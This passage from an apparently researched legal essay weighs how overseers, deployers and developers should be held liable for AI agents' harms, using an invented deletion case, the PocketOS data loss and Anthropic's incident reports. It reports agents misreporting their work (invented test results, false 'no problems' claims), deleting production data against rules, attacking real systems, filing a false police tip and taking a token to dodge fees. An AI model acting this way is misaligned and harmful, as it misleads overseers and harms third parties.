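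Yao notes a conflict of interest, because the company most likely to be sued usually controls the log. If a company altered records or failed to keep them, Yao suggests letting courts presume that the records would have counted against it. When an employer accuses its own engineer, that presumption should favour the engineer. Yao's scheme has not yet been tested against real judgments.

Logs can also help regulators check a company's claim that a system escaped human control. In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, argued that when companies had made this claim, audit trails later showed the system following instructions (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Brinsa notes that this is one official's view and not law.

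### When the agent's own account is wrong

A log usually includes what the agent wrote about its own work, which deserves less trust than the record of its actions. In the reports of file damage where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% acknowledged the harm, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People are more likely to report striking failures, so these are not the rates for ordinary work.

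An agent's false account can change how its overseer is judged. If an agent wrongly says that a command affects only test data and the engineer believes it, the engineer doesn't know that the command is destructive. They are probably not reckless either, unless they realised they had reason to distrust the description. Under an objective standard, the judgment depends on whether a reasonable overseer would have checked the command itself. An employer that has warned staff about false summaries can expect them to check the command before a deletion.

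An agent's confession needs the same caution. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reproduces a coding agent's explanation for deleting the data of Crane's company, PocketOS. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had broken its rules. Crane treats this as an admission "on the record". But the rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent had deleted the data through a request to a cloud provider. A language model writes such an explanation from the text available to it, and the explanation may not match what led to the action. An agent's "I didn't verify" also can't prove what any person knew.

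An agent's stated beliefs can be just as unhelpful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests after being told they were in a simulation. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attack.

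### The verdict on the 61st prompt

Deciding the invented case requires a few more assumptions. The prompt showed the whole command on one line, including the name of the live server. The engineer had opened the memo. Careful reading would have taken half of the hour-long session, and the agents would have waited as long as necessary for an answer.

Under an actual awareness standard, the engineer is not liable. Nothing suggests that they noticed the server's name in 1.4 seconds, and they were not wilfully blind, because they expected another harmless command and did not deliberately avoid finding out otherwise.

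The engineer is probably not liable under a recklessness standard either. The memo proves that they once learned of the general danger, but not that they were aware of taking a risk with live data when they clicked. The other sixty response times could change this. If the engineer answered the previous forty prompts in under two seconds each, they may well have noticed that they were no longer reading them. An employer's hearing might then find recklessness on the balance of probabilities, though a criminal court should still hesitate.

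Under an objective reasonableness standard, the engineer is liable for ordinary negligence. The danger was on the screen, the memo described it, and a reasonable engineer who couldn't keep up would have let two agents wait. The customer must also show that reading the prompt would probably have saved the database. That is likely here, because the prompt named the live server, whereas the prompts in Hossain's experiment gave no sign of the problem. Gross negligence would be hard to establish because most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

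Under the split design, which holds individuals to a recklessness standard and organisations to a reasonableness standard, the engineer pays nothing and the company owes the customer $400,000. The company is liable for the engineer's negligence and its own. Its memo is stronger evidence against the company than against the engineer, because management had known about this kind of deletion for a month and left the agent able to do it. The developer probably isn't liable, because its prompt displayed the command, unless a reasonable developer would have required a stronger confirmation before the agent could delete a database. The company can still retrain the engineer.

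The next table changes one fact at a time.

| Fact changed | Actual awareness | Recklessness | Objective reasonableness | Split design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable | The company pays |
| No memo | Not liable | Not liable | Probably liable | The company pays, and its own fault includes failing to warn |
| Prompt 3 instead of 61 | Not liable | Depends on earlier sessions | Liable | The company pays, and so does the engineer if reckless |
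| One agent instead of four | Not liable | Probably not liable | Clearly liable | The company pays, mainly for the engineer's negligence |

Without the memo, the engineer has a better defence, but most engineers know that deleting a live database is dangerous. The company's position hardly improves, because although nobody can accuse it of ignoring its own warning, it will have to explain why it didn't give one.

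If the engineer approved the command at prompt 3, an hour of harmless prompts can't explain it. They either brought a habit of approving without reading from earlier sessions or had decided not to read, and only the records of those sessions could help show which. But about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command even early in a session, so a fast approval at prompt 3 doesn't prove that the engineer had decided not to read.

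With only one agent to oversee, the engineer had plenty of time, which matters a great deal to whether their conduct was reasonable but less to whether it was reckless. Having no other work makes taking a risk harder to justify, but it doesn't prove that the engineer noticed the risk.

None of the three changes affects the result under actual awareness, because none of them shows what the engineer understood about the command.

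### PocketOS

Live Science dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent deleted the database with one request to the cloud provider Railway, and no person approved it, so the decisions to examine are earlier ones. PocketOS had left a powerful access token in a file the agent could read, and it had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Railway had allowed a single request to delete a live database immediately.

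Both sides published first-hand accounts, and both had an interest in the outcome. Crane wrote roughly thirty hours after the deletion and had already contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, and much of it promotes Railway's products.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane created it to manage web domains, and writes that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data and offered no way to limit its permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". An investigator could settle much of this by recovering the screen Crane saw when creating the token.

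Suppose a car-rental firm claimed against PocketOS because customers arrived on Saturday morning and the firm had no record of their bookings. The claim would fail under the actual awareness standard. Crane said that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. His statement is self-serving, but Railway's concession makes it believable.

The incident comes closer to meeting the recklessness standard. Crane had written safety rules into the agent's project settings, which suggests some awareness that agents can be destructive. But if Crane thought the token could only change domains, PocketOS was not aware that the agent could use it to delete customers' data.

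PocketOS would probably fail an objective standard on its backups, though perhaps not on the token. Crane acknowledges that Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups" (a volume is the unit of storage that held the database). The most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. A company whose customers can't operate without its data should have read that page and kept a newer copy elsewhere. Railway later recovered the data, so the rental firm could claim only for the disruption.

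Railway is in a weaker position on knowledge because it knew how its own system worked. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by direct request was final. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the documentation described such deletions as permanent. That warning helps Railway against a customer who could have read it, but it doesn't stop an agent that doesn't check the documentation.

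After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests. It made the change quickly, which suggests that the precaution was practical. American federal courts don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, but they may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was.

The case also shows a gap in the split design. Railway did not build, deploy or oversee the agent, yet it controlled the safeguard that would have mattered most. A drafter should state that outside providers remain liable under ordinary negligence and contract law.

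Cursor, which makes the coding tool, is easier to classify as a developer. Crane lists earlier public complaints about Cursor's agents, including one about a bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025. Those complaints are evidence of what Cursor knew, and would also be evidence of what PocketOS knew if Crane had read them before April.

Brinsa thinks the PocketOS incident complicates Ferguson's view that these systems simply follow instructions. The agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access people had given it, so the person who controls access is a better starting point for an investigation than the person who wrote the instructions.

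### The false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its own models had acted wrongly on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details of the incident from Anthropic's report. On 18 July, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and used a Philadelphia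 police form to submit a tip saying that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The standards apply here to how somebody worded the instructions and how soon Anthropic checked what the model had done, since there was again no approval to judge.

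Nobody at Anthropic was actually aware in July that the model was sending a tip to the police. Under the Model Penal Code, pretending to give the police information about an offence is a crime only for someone who knows that they have none. Recklessness would require evidence that whoever approved the instructions had thought about forms, but the list of prohibited actions proves only that they had thought about the more general risk of harm to real websites.

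A reasonable drafter would probably have noticed the gap, because forms submitted on randomly chosen pages often reach real people. The test could have stopped before submission or used copies of the pages. But a claim for damages normally requires a loss, and the spam filter prevented the most likely one. An objective standard would therefore have a practical effect here only if a regulation or company rule applied it without requiring proof of loss.

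The delay raises a harder problem because Anthropic's knowledge changed during it. For 72 days after the model sent the tip, Anthropic had only a record that nobody had noticed. It found the tip on 28 September and had actual knowledge from then on, but the police didn't learn of it until 7 October by their own account, or 8 October by Anthropic's. Anthropic says it was finishing a technical review during those last days. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

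Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, a superior can have reason to know what is in a report they never opened, but a transcript among hundreds of millions is a different case. In its earlier investigation of break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million, and an automated first stage selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. If the law treated a company as knowing everything in its records, the company could protect itself by recording less.

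A better question is when a reasonable search would have found the tip. Anthropic had announced three break-ins on 30 July, so from then on it had good reason to look for other harmful actions on real websites. Two months seems long for a test designed to act on live pages, though the volume of records is a valid excuse. Outsiders can't easily check that excuse, because Anthropic holds the transcripts. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, responded to the report by calling for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

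Bot Mutiny describes another case, a statistics project in which Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. A researcher who saw the request, understood it and let the work continue would have known what was happening. One who saw only the finished figures would not have known, but a reasonable researcher in that position might have asked how the agent got data that normally cost money.

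### Model clauses

These clauses cover a person who approves an agent's actions. A drafter would still have to define the terms and choose the sanction.

For actual awareness:

> An overseer is responsible for harm from an action they approved if they knew it would cause harm of that kind. An overseer who believed it probably would and deliberately avoided finding out is treated as knowing.

Under this clause, an overseer who never reads anything avoids blame, so a company that adopts the clause also needs a rule against knowingly approving unread commands on listed systems.

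For recklessness:

An overseer is responsible if they are aware that an agent could damage live data and that nobody has checked the action, and they let it go ahead without justification. They may be aware of this when they approve the action or when they choose a setting that allows it.

This clause covers both the person who switches off checks in March and the one who skips a check in June. But it discourages people from reading warnings and reporting near misses, so the drafter should pair it with warnings that staff can't avoid and protection for the reports they make.

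For objective reasonableness:

An overseer is responsible if someone who had the training the post requires, saw the same screen and had the same workload would have refused the action, checked it, or reported that they could not check it properly. An overseer who carried out the required check with care is not responsible for a danger they missed.

Without the words about reporting, every overseer at an overstretched firm could cite their workload as a defense. The last sentence gives people a reason to do the required check just for show, so the list of checks should be short and hard to complete without reading the command.

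For the split design:

An overseer pays compensation only for harm they knew would follow or consciously risked. The deployer is liable for harm that reasonable staffing, training and permissions would have prevented, and for harm its overseers cause through negligence. The developer is liable for harm that a reasonable design or warning would have prevented. If either organisation fails to produce records it had a duty to keep, a court may presume that the missing records would have supported the other side.

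A deployer could misuse this clause by handing its own decisions to the overseer. If a company lets each engineer choose the permissions and the number of agents, it can argue that the engineer consciously took every risk that followed. The drafter should make the deployer responsible for those choices even when an employee makes them.
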